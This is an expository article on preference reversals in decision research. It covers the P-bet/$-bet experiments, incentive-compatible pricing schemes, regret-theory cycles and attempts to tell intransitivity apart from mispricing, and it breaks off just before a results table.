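# Preference reversals between choosing, rating and pricing

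## What does it mean for two ways of asking about a preference to disagree?

A preference reversal occurs when two ways of finding out what a person prefers rank the same two options in opposite orders. Psychologists and economists have studied such reversals since around 1970, first with gambles and later with consumer goods, legal damages and states of health. Reversals matter to anyone who treats people's answers as a measure of what they want, including survey designers, health economists and developers of AI systems.

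One bet gives a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. A second bet gives a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Many people who have to pick one would rather play the first, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of them put the higher price on the second. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) designed the pair to bring out this pattern in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They called a bet with a high chance of a modest prize a P-bet, and a bet with a low chance of a large prize a $-bet.

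On average the two bets pay almost the same. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The P-bet's expected value is 0.99 × $4 minus 0.01 × $1, or $3.95, and the $-bet's is 0.33 × $16 minus 0.67 × $2, or $3.94. Preferring either bet is therefore not odd, but it is odd that the same person prefers one when choosing and the other when pricing.

### Four kinds of question

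Researchers use the term "response mode" for the kind of answer a question asks for. In choice, the simplest mode, a person picks one option from a set, and that option ranks first. In rating, the person scores each option on a scale, such as attractiveness, and the option with the higher score ranks higher. In pricing, the person states the most they would pay for each option or the least they would sell it for, and the option with the higher price ranks higher.

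In matching, the person fills in a missing value so that two options become equally good. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, give the example of a person who is shown a 10 percent chance of $2,500 and asked what chance of $750 would be equally attractive. Someone who answers 25 percent should then rank a 40 percent chance of $750 above the $2,500 gamble, and a 15 percent chance of $750 below it. One matched value therefore implies the person's preferences in many comparisons they were not asked to make.

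Pricing is a form of matching in which the missing value is an amount of money. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) group the two together as "valuations" and explain how a valuation implies a ranking. For example, someone who values an even chance of 30 at less than 14 has implicitly ranked a sure payment of 14 above the gamble. A valuation above 14 implies the opposite ranking.

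A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person considers exactly as good as the gamble. It can differ from the gamble's expected value. Birnbaum, Coffey and colleagues (1992) consider a judge who decides that a 50-50 chance of $96 or nothing is worth $24, half its expected value of $48. Economists account for such caution with utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the person, which may rise more slowly than the amount of money. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the utility of $0 is 0 and the utility of $96 is 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5. The judge considers $24 equally good, so its utility must also be 0.5, which means that the first $24 adds as much utility as the next $72.

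The difference between buying and selling prices affects what counts as a reversal. Someone who names a selling price compares playing the bet with holding the cash, so an honest selling price is a certainty equivalent, and expected utility theory requires it to be higher for the preferred bet. Someone who buys a bet for $3 has spent the $3 whether the bet wins or loses, which lowers every outcome by $3. Because of that shift, as Lichtenstein and Slovic point out in a footnote, a person with suitably curved utilities could choose one bet, offer more money for the other, and still obey expected utility theory.

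### Procedure invariance

If a person has settled preferences, equivalent ways of asking about them should produce the same ranking of options. This requirement is called procedure invariance. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compare it with measuring weight. One can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by weighing each alone on a kitchen scale. Both methods should pick out the same object, since each object has a single mass and both instruments respond to it.

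The standard theory of choice assigns each option x a single value, v(x). In a choice, the person takes the option with the larger v. An honest rating goes up as v goes up. A selling price is the sum of money whose utility equals v(x), and since more money is better than less, the option with the larger v gets the larger price. A match is the point at which two options have the same v. Every procedure therefore puts the options in the same order, even if the numbers look nothing alike (a rating of 14 and a price of $3.80, say). If two procedures give different orders, they can't both be faithful reports of a single v. Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that without this stability, nobody can represent a person's preferences as maximizing utility. He pairs procedure invariance with description invariance, the separate requirement that describing the same options differently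 should not change their ranking.

Goldstein and Einhorn (1989), in *Expression Theory and the Measurement of Apparently Labile Values*, keep the assumption that preferences are stable but drop the assumption that people report them faithfully. In their model, a person has one consistent set of preferences among gambles but expresses it differently on different response scales, and so can choose A over B while rating B as more attractive. A reversal on its own therefore shows that the two assumptions, one value per option and undistorted answers, can't both be true, but it doesn't show which is false.

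Another background assumption is transitivity, which means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Suppose a person chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but asks $3.50 for the P-bet and $6 for the $-bet. If the prices are true equivalents, then $3.50 is as good as the P-bet, the P-bet is better than the $-bet, and the $-bet is as good as $6. Together, these imply that $3.50 is better than $6, which is absurd for anyone who prefers more money to less. Slovic sets out this chain in general form and concludes that the person's preferences run in a circle, the prices do not match what the person would choose, or both. A mismatch between prices and choices is a failure of procedure invariance.

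Economists had reason to dislike either answer. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) thought the problem went beyond intransitivity. They wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggest that no optimization principle of any sort lies behind even the simplest human choices.

### What people answer, and what they have in view

Two questions about the same pair of bets can differ both in the kind of answer they call for and in whether people see the bets together. People see both bets when they choose, but usually see one at a time when they price. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) separate these differences using a distinction that Goldstein and Einhorn had drawn in 1987. The evaluation scale is the nature of the answer, such as which option to accept,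 how much to pay or how happy one would be. The evaluation mode is whether people judge the options side by side (joint evaluation) or each one without the others in view (separate evaluation). The terms are easy to confuse because Goldstein and Einhorn called the evaluation mode the "response method", while the older phrase "response mode" corresponds to the evaluation scale.

The standard gamble experiment changes both at once, and at least one of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants noticed. Asked to explain his answers, he said that his assessment of the $-bet had changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something." In *Cognitive Processes in Preference Reversals*, Schkade and Johnson (1989) used a computer to track how people looked up information about the bets. They also found that people often compared the options directly when choosing, but considered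 them one after the other when pricing or rating.

An experimenter can also change either the mode or the scale and hold the other fixed. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which every participant said how much salary they would pay a job candidate, and the only difference was whether they saw one candidate or two. The ranking still reversed, and since the scale was the same, the mode must have been responsible. An experimenter can instead keep both bets in view and ask for prices rather than a choice, so that any reversal has to come from the scale. Ratings and prices can disagree too. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) report that Goldstein and Einhorn found gambles that people rated as more attractive but priced lower.

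A person who prices twenty bets in a row remembers some of the earlier ones and may compare the current bet with them. Hsee and colleagues therefore treat joint and separate evaluation as the ends of a continuum, and consider separate evaluation pure only when each person sees only one option.

### Counting reversals

Suppose 100 people choose between a P-bet and a $-bet and also name a selling price for each. Everyone falls into one of four cells. The counts are invented.

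| | Higher price on the P-bet | Higher price on the $-bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the P-bet | a = 20 | b = 40 | 60 |
| Chooses the $-bet | c = 10 | d = 30 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The people in cells a and d are consistent. The 40 in cell b choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher, and the 10 in cell c do the opposite.

The totals tell us that 60 people choose the safer P-bet but only 30 price it higher. The 20 people in cell a belong to both groups, so they drop out when we subtract one from the other:

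(a + b) − (a + c) = b − c = 40 − 10 = 30.

The share choosing the P-bet therefore exceeds the share pricing it higher exactly when b is larger than c. O'Donoghue and colleagues give the same proof and put the result in terms of risk: if b is larger than c, people look more risk averse in their choices than in their valuations. (The arithmetic needs everyone to fall in one of the four cells, so an experimenter must have some rule for people who name equal prices.)

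This equivalence lets an experimenter measure the gap with two separate groups, one that only chooses and one that only prices. But the gap gives only the difference between b and c, not their sizes. With the totals in the table held fixed, b could be 30 and c zero, or b could be 60 and c 30, so the number of people who reverse could be anything from 30 to 90. To find the actual number, the experimenter has to ask the same people both questions.

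Counting everyone who is inconsistent, b plus c, can mislead because people make slips. Imagine that 60 people firmly prefer the P-bet and 40 the $-bet, and that each has a 1 in 10 chance of giving the wrong answer in each task, independently. Someone who prefers the P-bet lands in cell b by choosing correctly and slipping in pricing, and we expect 60 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 5.4 people to do this. Someone who prefers the $-bet lands there by slipping in choosing and pricing correctly, which adds 40 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.6. That makes 9 people in cell b, and the same calculation gives 9 for cell c. So 18 people in 100 look inconsistent although nobody's preference has changed. A large difference between b and c is harder to explain by such slips, although O'Donoghue and colleagues show that stable preferences can still produce one if answers are noisier in one task than in the other.

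Reversal percentages can mislead when the groups differ in size. In the example with slips, 58 people end up choosing the P-bet and 42 the $-bet, so the 9 reversals in each direction are 16 percent of the first group and 21 percent of the second. Someone who compared only those rates would see an asymmetry even though the counts are equal.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also cared about direction because they had predicted it. Their earlier work suggested that probabilities mostly govern choices, while the amounts to win or lose mostly govern prices. If so, people should choose the P-bet and overprice the $-bet, and they have no corresponding reason to do the reverse. Lichtenstein and Slovic called the reversals in cell b "predicted" and those in cell c "unpredicted". They thought unpredicted reversals were hard to rationalize under any theory of decision making, except perhaps as carelessness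 or a change of strategy partway through. Cell c is therefore a rough measure of the sheer inconsistency in an experiment, and cell b was larger than cell c in all three of their experiments.

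## How often do people choose one gamble and put a higher price on the other?

The prediction that people would choose the P-bet and overprice the $-bet grew out of a 1968 study, *Relative Importance of Probabilities and Payoffs in Risk Taking* (republished as Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2006). The study describes a simple gamble by four numbers: the probability of winning, the amount to win, the probability of losing and the amount to lose. Slovic and Lichtenstein suggest that people pay most attention to whichever of these they believe matters most for the decision. For example, someone with little money and a great fear of losing it might look almost entirely at the amount to lose.

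Slovic recounts that people paid attention mainly to the probabilities when they chose between gambles or rated how attractive a gamble was. When they priced a gamble, the price varied with the amount they could win if they liked it, and with the amount they could lose if they disliked it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and lowering it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, but that they don't lower it enough. One of their 1971 pairs shows why this would inflate the price of one bet more than the other. The P-bet gives an 80 percent chance of winning $4 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50 cents. The $-bet gives a 10 percent chance of winning $40 and a 90 percent chance of losing $1. Both have an expected value of $3.10, so a person who starts from the amount to win has to come down by 90 cents for the P-bet and by $36.90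 for the $-bet. If she makes only nine-tenths of each reduction, she prices the P-bet at $3.19 and the $-bet at $6.79. When she chooses between the bets, she has no such starting point, and if she gives the most weight to the probabilities, she takes the P-bet.

### The 1971 experiments

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose one bet from each pair and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. All the money was imaginary. Lichtenstein and Slovic analysed six pairs that had no bets in common.

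The students chose the P-bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the $-bet in 88 percent of cases. On average they priced the $-bets $3.56 above expected value and the P-bets 7 cents below it. Of the 173 students, 127 put the higher price on the $-bet every time they had chosen the P-bet. Students reported preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent, so they weren't choosing at random between bets they cared little about.

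In their second experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 74 students and reported results for 66. The students chose within a more varied set of 49 pairs and then named buying prices, again for imaginary money. Buyers are more cautious than sellers, and these students no longer overpriced the $-bets, which they priced on average 4 cents below expected value. Predicted reversals became less common and unpredicted ones more common. This is awkward for expected utility theory, which rules out reversals with selling prices and doesn't explain why they should be more frequent there than with buying prices.

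The larger set of bets also let the experimenters check separately what affected choices and what affected prices. Students chose the P-bet 73 percent of the time when the $-bet had the larger possible loss, but only 34 percent of the time when the P-bet did. The size of the losses had no such effect on their prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated 0.55 with the number of students who priced the $-bet higher, but −0.03 with the number who chose the P-bet. Probabilities varied too little across these pairs to show an effect, so this experiment supports a difference between losses and prizes more directly than one between probabilities and payoffs.

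### Paying people to name honest prices

A sceptic could say that students who stand to gain nothing have no reason to think about their prices. Paying them is harder than it sounds, however. If a seller simply receives the price she names, she will name a high one. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised a scheme in 1964 that is meant to remove this temptation. It has four steps:

1. The person owns a bet and names the lowest price at which she would sell it.
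2. The experimenter draws an offer at random.
3. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet and receives the amount of the offer.
4. If the offer is lower than her price, she keeps the bet and plays it.

Suppose the bet is worth $4 to her. If she names $6 and the offer is $5, she keeps a bet worth $4 when she could have had $5. If she names $3 and the offer is $3.50, she sells a bet worth $4 for $3.50. If the offer is above both her stated price and $4, or below both, she does what she would have done had she named $4. A false price can lose her money but never gain her any, because her price determines only whether she sells, while the random draw determines how much she gets. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, compares the scheme to a second-price auction against a machine that bids at random, and adds that the argument for honesty relies on an axiom of expected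 utility theory, a point economists overlooked for more than a decade.

Lichtenstein and Slovic used this scheme in their third experiment. They tested 14 male undergraduates individually, explained at length why honest pricing was in their interest, and gave them practice rounds. Each student made each choice three times and set each price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. Only the last answers counted. The student then played the bets on a roulette wheel for between 80 cents and $8.

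Predicted reversals far outnumbered unpredicted ones here too. The table shows each kind as a share of all answers and, in brackets, as a share of the answers in which the person made the same choice between the bets.

| Experiment | Chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet higher | Chose the $-bet, priced the P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 42.5% (83%) | 3.1% (6%) |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 27.1% (51%) | 12.7% (27%) |
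| Selling prices, real money | 32.1% (56%) | 4.8% (11%) |

Fourteen people is a small sample, but they had every opportunity to correct a careless answer, and eleven of them still made predicted reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether slips alone could explain the results. They supposed that the P-bet is truly preferred with some probability p, the same in both tasks, and that people report the opposite of their true preference at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. Under these assumptions, p(1 − p) can be calculated from the four cells of the table. It can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, but the three experiments gave values between 0.27 and 0.32. Sampling error could explain the excess if p were one half, but then the two kinds of reversal would have to be equally common, and they plainly weren't. This rules out slips at fixed rates, though not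 every kind of noise.

After the real-money experiment, the experimenter interviewed the eleven students who had reversed and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. To those who held out, he described a money pump, a series of trades that loses money for someone with inconsistent preferences. For example, someone who prices the $-bet at $6 and the P-bet at $3.50 but prefers the P-bet would buy the $-bet from the experimenter for $6, swap it for the P-bet, and sell the P-bet back for $3.50. She would then own no bets and be $2.50 poorer, and the experimenter could start again. Three more students gave in when they heard this. The last two refused and insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt about the bets.

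One student defended his price for a $-bet by saying it was less than half the amount he could win. The experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36. The student admitted that he had looked at the odds when choosing but thought about "relative point value" when pricing.

Harold Lindman published separate evidence of reversals in the same year. According to Braga, he didn't report how often individuals reversed, but the gamble with the highest average price tended not to be the one people chose most often. By the sixth time people did the task, their prices had moved closer to their choices.

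### A casino in Las Vegas

Students playing for a few dollars might behave differently from gamblers risking their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972), a research bulletin that preceded their 1973 journal article, reports a repeat of the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino. A professional dealer ran the game with a computer screen and a roulette wheel. Over ten weeks, 44 people completed 53 games, each lasting one to four hours. Seven of the players were casino dealers, and others included a mathematician, a sheep rancher and an Air Force pilot.

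Players bought 250 chips and chose how much each chip was worth, from 5 cents to $5. Nobody chose more than 25 cents, and the chips were worth 5 cents in 32 of the 53 games. The stakes were modest for a casino, although one player won $83.50 and another lost $82.75.

Half of the pairs had positive expected values. In one, the P-bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The $-bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both have an expected value of 9 chips. Slovic reports that 87 percent of the players who chose the P-bet in this pair asked a higher price for the $-bet. Across all the pairs with positive expected values, players chose the P-bet 229 times and then priced the $-bet higher in 185 of those cases (81 percent). Of the 255 times they chose the $-bet, they priced the P-bet higher 25 times (10 percent).

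The other half of the pairs were mirror images with the wins and losses exchanged. The P-bet above became an 11 in 12 chance of losing 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of winning 24. The $-bet became a 2 in 12 chance of losing 79 and a 10 in 12 chance of winning 5. Each bet now loses 9 chips on average, and a player who didn't want to play one could state how much he would pay the dealer to take it away.

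Lichtenstein and Slovic expected the reversal to change direction for these bets. A player pricing a bad bet would start from the amount he could lose and again adjust too little, so the $-bet's large loss would make him offer too much to escape it. He would then sometimes choose the $-bet but put a higher value on the P-bet. Players did this in 85 (76 percent) of the 112 cases in which they chose the $-bet. They made the opposite reversal in 46 of 236 cases (20 percent).

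If this result holds, it rules out two mundane explanations for the reversals with favourable bets. Players might inflate their prices because they think it gives them an edge, or because a high price makes them more likely to keep the bet and play it. Either habit would also raise the price of an unfavourable $-bet, which would make the predicted reversal less likely.

The evidence for the unfavourable bets is less secure, though, because Lichtenstein and Slovic left out every pair in which a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one. They assumed that people price attractive and unattractive bets by different processes. This removed 46 of 530 answers for the favourable pairs but 182 of 530 for the unfavourable ones. In 134 of those 182, the player had put a positive price on the $-bet and a negative price on the P-bet, so none of the 134 could have been a predicted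 reversal. If the player had chosen the P-bet in just 40 of them, adding the 134 to the retained answers would give 86 unpredicted reversals and 85 predicted ones. The result for favourable bets is much more secure. Predicted reversals outnumbered unpredicted ones by 185 to 25, and would still outnumber them however the 46 missing answers were counted.

### The economists try to make it go away

In 1979, Grether and Plott wrote that they had set out to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen objections and possible flaws that would make reversals irrelevant to economic theory. One was that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have led participants to behave oddly.

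Grether and Plott worried mainly that most earlier participants had played for imaginary stakes, since people may not make the effort to think carefully without real money at stake. They didn't think the real-money experiment of 1971 settled this, because the students had played for points and learned the exchange rate only afterwards. They also worried about income effects. A person who plays every bet for real gets richer or poorer during the session, which may change how much risk she wants to take.

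They therefore tested two groups on the 1971 pairs. One group received a flat $7 whatever they answered. The other played for real money, with prices set by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme. To keep winnings from piling up during the session, the experimenters picked one of each person's choices or prices at random at the end and paid out on that alone.

Braga reports that in the flat-fee group, 56 percent of the choices of a P-bet were inconsistent with the prices. The figure was 70 percent in the group with real incentives, which were supposed to remove the reversals.

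Grether and Plott also considered whether reversals come from a bargaining habit. People asked for a "selling price" may name more than they would accept, as they would with a real buyer, even though the offer here is random and holding out can't raise it. In a second experiment, they avoided the term and asked for the exact dollar amount that would leave the person indifferent between the money and the bet. Reversals were about as frequent. Allowing people to say they were indifferent between two bets didn't remove the reversals either.

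In 1982, other economists tried to make the payoffs matter more to participants. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel multiplied the face value of the payoffs by 100, in play money, and had 84 people share 2,000 real Swiss francs in proportion to what they earned. People reversed 45 percent of their P-bet choices, compared with 67 percent for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's experiment. Repeating the whole procedure made no significant difference. Reilly put $4 in cash on each participant's desk at the start, because people in an earlier session had told him the losses didn't feel real. He saw somewhat fewer reversals, but he had changed several other things at once. When he told people the expected values of the bets, the rate fell significantly but remained high.

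These results make it hard to attribute reversals to inattention or low pay. They also show that the rate of reversals varies. Slovic reports that Knez and Smith still found reversals in 1986 when they let people trade bets in an experimental market, but that Chu and Chu and then Cox and Grether eliminated them in the 1990s, using markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

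Braga, who refers to a longer review by Seidl (2002), judges the phenomenon robust because different researchers have found it with different designs. He measures it by the excess of predicted over unpredicted reversals, although some economists have reported only the total number of inconsistencies. Collins and James (2015) still described it as "resistant to solution for decades". They caution that experiments can reduce reversals just by getting people's other answers to match their choices better, which doesn't require people to be rational in any deeper sense.

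### Ratings against prices

The 1968 study grouped ratings with choices. If that is right, people should also rate the P-bet as more attractive but price the $-bet higher. Goldstein and Einhorn found this pattern in 1987 with selling prices.

In *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) studied the same disagreement using gambles with one prize and no losses. They made 36 gambles by combining six probabilities, from 5 to 94 percent, with six prizes, from $3 to $56.70. Some students rated each gamble's attractiveness from 0 to 80, and others stated the most they would pay to play it. The order of the gambles by average rating differed from their order by average price.

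They proposed that people value probabilities and prizes in the same way in both tasks but combine them differently, adding them in ratings and multiplying them in prices. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a person's subjective values are 0.9 for the first gamble's probability and 0.3 for its prize, and 0.4 for the second gamble's probability and 0.7 for its prize. Adding gives 1.2 for the first gamble and 1.1 for the second, so the first gets the higher rating. Multiplying gives 0.27 and 0.28, so the second gets the higher price. However, when the set of gambles included zero and negative outcomes, the order of the ratings changed in a way that suggested more people were multiplying in their ratings too.

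In the previous experiment, nobody gave both kinds of answer. Mellers, Chang and colleagues (1992), in *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, had 48 students rate 36 gambles and give buying and selling prices for them, with the order of the three tasks varied. The students also compared 225 pairs, saying which gamble they preferred and how strongly. The procedures again produced systematically different rankings of the gambles. In a further experiment, which turned the prizes into losses, people rated each gamble's unattractiveness and risk and stated the most they would pay to avoid it. Those rankings also disagreed.

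In the most telling version, another 24 students received $10 and played four gambles at the end, one from each task. For ratings and for prices, the experimenters drew two gambles at random, and the student played whichever one she had rated or priced higher. For the comparisons, they drew a pair, and she played the one she had said she preferred. A price served only to rank one gamble above another, as a rating did. The experimenters never compared her prices with a random offer, and she never sold anything. Her best policy was therefore to put the gambles in the same order every time, but the students' orders still differed from one task to the next.

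## Do the gamble reversals come from the payment scheme, from intransitive preferences or from pricing?

Someone who chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher has given three answers, one choice and two prices. In the 1980s, researchers disagreed about why people answer this way. Some economists blamed the payment scheme, which they thought could lead a person with transitive preferences to misstate what a bet was worth to her. Others accepted all three answers as accurate and concluded that preferences can be intransitive. Psychologists thought that people use different mental processes to price bets and to choose between them, so the prices and the choice don't express the same preferences.

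These three explanations lead to different predictions. If the payment scheme causes the reversals, they should disappear when experimenters pay people in some other way or don't pay them at all. If preferences are intransitive, people should sometimes choose A over B, B over C and C over A even when they only make choices. If people misprice bets, someone who says a bet is worth $6 to her should sometimes choose $4 over the bet.

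### How a payment scheme could mislead a careful person

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme, in which a random offer decides whether a seller keeps her bet, rewards her for stating her true price only if she obeys two rules of expected utility theory. The independence axiom requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 10 percent chance of A to a 10 percent chance of B, provided the other 90 percent brings the same outcome in both cases. The reduction axiom requires her to care only about the overall probability of each outcome, so a 10 percent chance of playing a bet with a 50 percent chance of $7 should be the same to her as a 5 percent chance of $7.

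Suppose someone prefers a sure $3 to an even chance of $7, but prefers a 5 percent chance of $7 to a 10 percent chance of $3. She has broken at least one of these rules. Her preferences still don't form a cycle, and many people would find them reasonable, since part of the appeal of the sure $3 is its certainty.

Braga gives an example of how such a person might misstate a price. A bet is worth £2.50 to its owner, and both her price and the random offer must be a whole number of pounds from £1 to £5. If she names £3, she has a 2 in 5 chance of keeping the bet and a 1 in 5 chance each of receiving £3, £4 or £5. If she names £4, she has a 3 in 5 chance of keeping the bet and a 1 in 5 chance each of receiving £4 or £5. Her choice between these prices matters only when the offer is £3. She would rather have £3 than the bet, so she will name £3 if her preferences satisfy independence. If they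 violate it, she may prefer the overall set of chances she gets by naming £4, even though she would swap the bet for £3 if someone simply offered it.

Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, proved that the payment scheme reveals certainty equivalents if and only if people maximize expected utility. They also constructed a reversal, using a theory in which the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. The P-bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. The $-bet gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. The seller in their example values the P-bet at $3.07 and the $-bet at $3.04, so she chooses the P-bet. But her best selling prices under the payment scheme are $3.43 for the P-bet and $4.33 for the $-bet, so she reverses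 even though her preferences are transitive and she acts in her own interest.

Charles Holt had made a related argument in 1986 about paying participants for only one task, picked at random. He supposed that people treat the whole experiment as a single lottery. In the simplest case, a participant has a 1 in 3 chance each of playing the bet she chose, being held to her price for the P-bet, and being held to her price for the $-bet. If she violates independence, which bet she wants to choose may depend on what she could get from the two pricing tasks. She might therefore choose the P-bet in the experiment although she would choose the $-bet if that were her only task.

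In 1988, Uzi Segal kept the independence axiom but dropped the reduction axiom. In his model, the seller treats the payment scheme as having two stages. She first learns whether the offer is below her price. If it is, she plays the bet. Otherwise, she then learns how large the offer is. She replaces each second-stage gamble with the sure amount she finds equally good, rather than multiplying the probabilities of the two stages. With suitable numbers, she chooses the P-bet but asks a higher price for the $-bet.

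All three arguments show that a reversal could come from the experiment, but none convincingly explains why reversals are so much more common in one direction. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991) point out in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* that Karni and Safra give one numerical example of the common reversal but no general explanation of why it is the common one. Braga adds that if the seller in that example treated the whole experiment as one lottery, as Holt supposed, she would reverse in the opposite direction, choosing the $-bet but asking $3.24 for it and $4.00 for the P-bet. In Segal's example the two prices, $3.82 and $3.85, are much closer together than the students' average prices in the first 1971 experiment.

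People reverse their preferences even when their answers don't affect their pay, as the 1971 students with imaginary money and Grether and Plott's flat-fee group did. This is a bigger problem for the view that the payment scheme causes the reversals.

Changing the payment scheme doesn't remove the reversals. In *Preference Reversals Without the Independence Axiom*, Cox and Epstein (1989) had people value both bets in a pair, play the one they valued more highly, and sell the other to the experimenters for a flat fee. A substantial proportion of the answers still conflicted. Mellers and colleagues used prices only to rank gambles and also found different orders.

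Holt's worry still applies to experiments on risk in general. Harrison and a colleague at Georgia State University estimated people's attitudes to risk under payment procedures that require independence and under procedures that don't. The estimates differed significantly for a model of the kind Karni and Safra used. Experimenters who measure attitudes to risk should therefore choose their payment scheme carefully, even if the scheme doesn't produce the reversals.

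### Could preferences run in a circle?

Loomes and Sugden (1983), in *A Rationale for Preference Reversal*, proposed that people reverse their preferences because they anticipate regret. In regret theory, a person's satisfaction with an outcome depends partly on what she would have received from the other option. Winning $4 feels worse if the other bet would have paid $16, and better if it would have lost money.

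Three options from the 1991 experiment illustrate the theory. A ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides what each one pays.

| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-bet | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| P-bet | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| Sure amount | £4 | £4 | £4 |

In Loomes and Sugden's theory, a person compares what two options would pay on each ticket and gives the better one a score for its advantage. She weights the scores by probability and chooses the option with the higher total. The key assumption is that large differences count disproportionately, so the score for getting £18 rather than £4 is larger than the sum of the scores for £18 rather than £8 and for £8 rather than £4.

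Suppose her scores are 2 for £8 rather than £4, 4 for £4 rather than nothing, 6 for £18 rather than £8, 8 for £8 rather than nothing, and 10 for £18 rather than £4. (The scores are invented.) She then makes these choices:

- Between the two bets, the P-bet is better on tickets 31–60 and gets 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The $-bet is better on tickets 1–30 and gets 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. She takes the P-bet.
- Between the $-bet and £4, the $-bet gets 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 and the £4 gets 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. She takes the $-bet.
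- Between the P-bet and £4, the P-bet gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the £4 gets 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. She takes the £4.

She prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to £4, and £4 to the P-bet. Her certainty equivalent is therefore above £4 for the $-bet and below £4 for the P-bet, so she prices the $-bet higher even when she answers honestly. For options arranged like these, regret theory rules out the opposite cycle, so it can explain why reversals are more common in one direction. If large differences didn't count disproportionately, the theory would be the same as expected utility theory and there would be no cycles.

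In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden argue that a person with circular preferences need not be vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that takes her round the circle until she is bankrupt. They extend the theory to choices from more than two options, and in the extended version nobody can exploit her this way.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden tested regret theory by asking 200 people only to make choices. Each person faced twenty pairs, including all three pairings from each of five sets of three options, and could go back and change any answer. At the end, a die roll picked one choice to play for real. Of the 200 people, 98 made circular choices only in the direction that regret theory allows, 19 only in the other direction, and 11 in both directions, while 72 made no circular choices.

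Nobody named a price in this experiment, so neither mispricing nor the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme could have produced the circular choices. Holt's argument doesn't explain them either. If a person treats the twenty choices as a single lottery, choosing in a circle in either direction gives her the same 1 in 20 chance of each of the three options, so she has no reason to favour one direction. The imbalance between the two directions is strong evidence that some people's choices really are circular.

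It doesn't follow that circular preferences cause most reversals. Under regret theory, someone who prefers the P-bet above to the $-bet must also prefer a sure £8 to the $-bet, since £8 does at least as well as the P-bet on every ticket. She therefore can't price the $-bet above £8. But Braga notes that many people who choose a P-bet ask for much more than the P-bet's prize when they price the $-bet.

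The circles also depend on how experimenters display the options. Loomes and colleagues used a grid like the table above, which makes it easy to compare payoffs ticket by ticket. Braga describes later experiments in which Starmer and Sugden showed each bet on its own strip. The circles were still lopsided but less frequent. Grether and Plott showed their bets as pie charts, which make that comparison no easier than strips do, and they found many reversals.

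A 1989 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden gives more support to the regret explanation. One group of 93 people only made choices, while another 93 chose between the same bets and priced them. If the second group priced honestly, their prices implied about 12 circular choices in the direction regret theory allows and 6 in the other. The first group made 14 and 4, so there was no clear sign that people priced bets differently from how they chose them. However, the P-bets paid out only 60 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 81 to 97 percent in most earlier experiments, and the reversals were less lopsided than usual. Circular choices may account for more of the reversals with bets like these than with the original ones.

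### Sorting the reversals

In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) designed an experiment to separate circular preferences from mispricing. People chose between the bets in each pair and stated a cash value for each bet. They also chose between each bet and a sure amount, which the experimenters had fixed in advance for that pair. The experiment can distinguish the two explanations whenever someone chooses the P-bet, prices the $-bet higher, and the sure amount lies between her two prices.

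Suppose a person chooses the P-bet over the $-bet but prices the P-bet at $3.50 and the $-bet at $6. If she is also offered a choice between each bet and a sure $4, her prices imply that she will take the $-bet over the $4, and the $4 over the P-bet. If she does both, her choices match her prices, but her preferences are intransitive. If she instead takes the $4 over either bet, her preferences are transitive, with the $4 first, the P-bet second and the $-bet last. In that case she has overpriced the $-bet, since she valued it at $6 but turned it down for $4.

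The table shows all four possible results, with Braga's figures for the 620 reversals that could be sorted.

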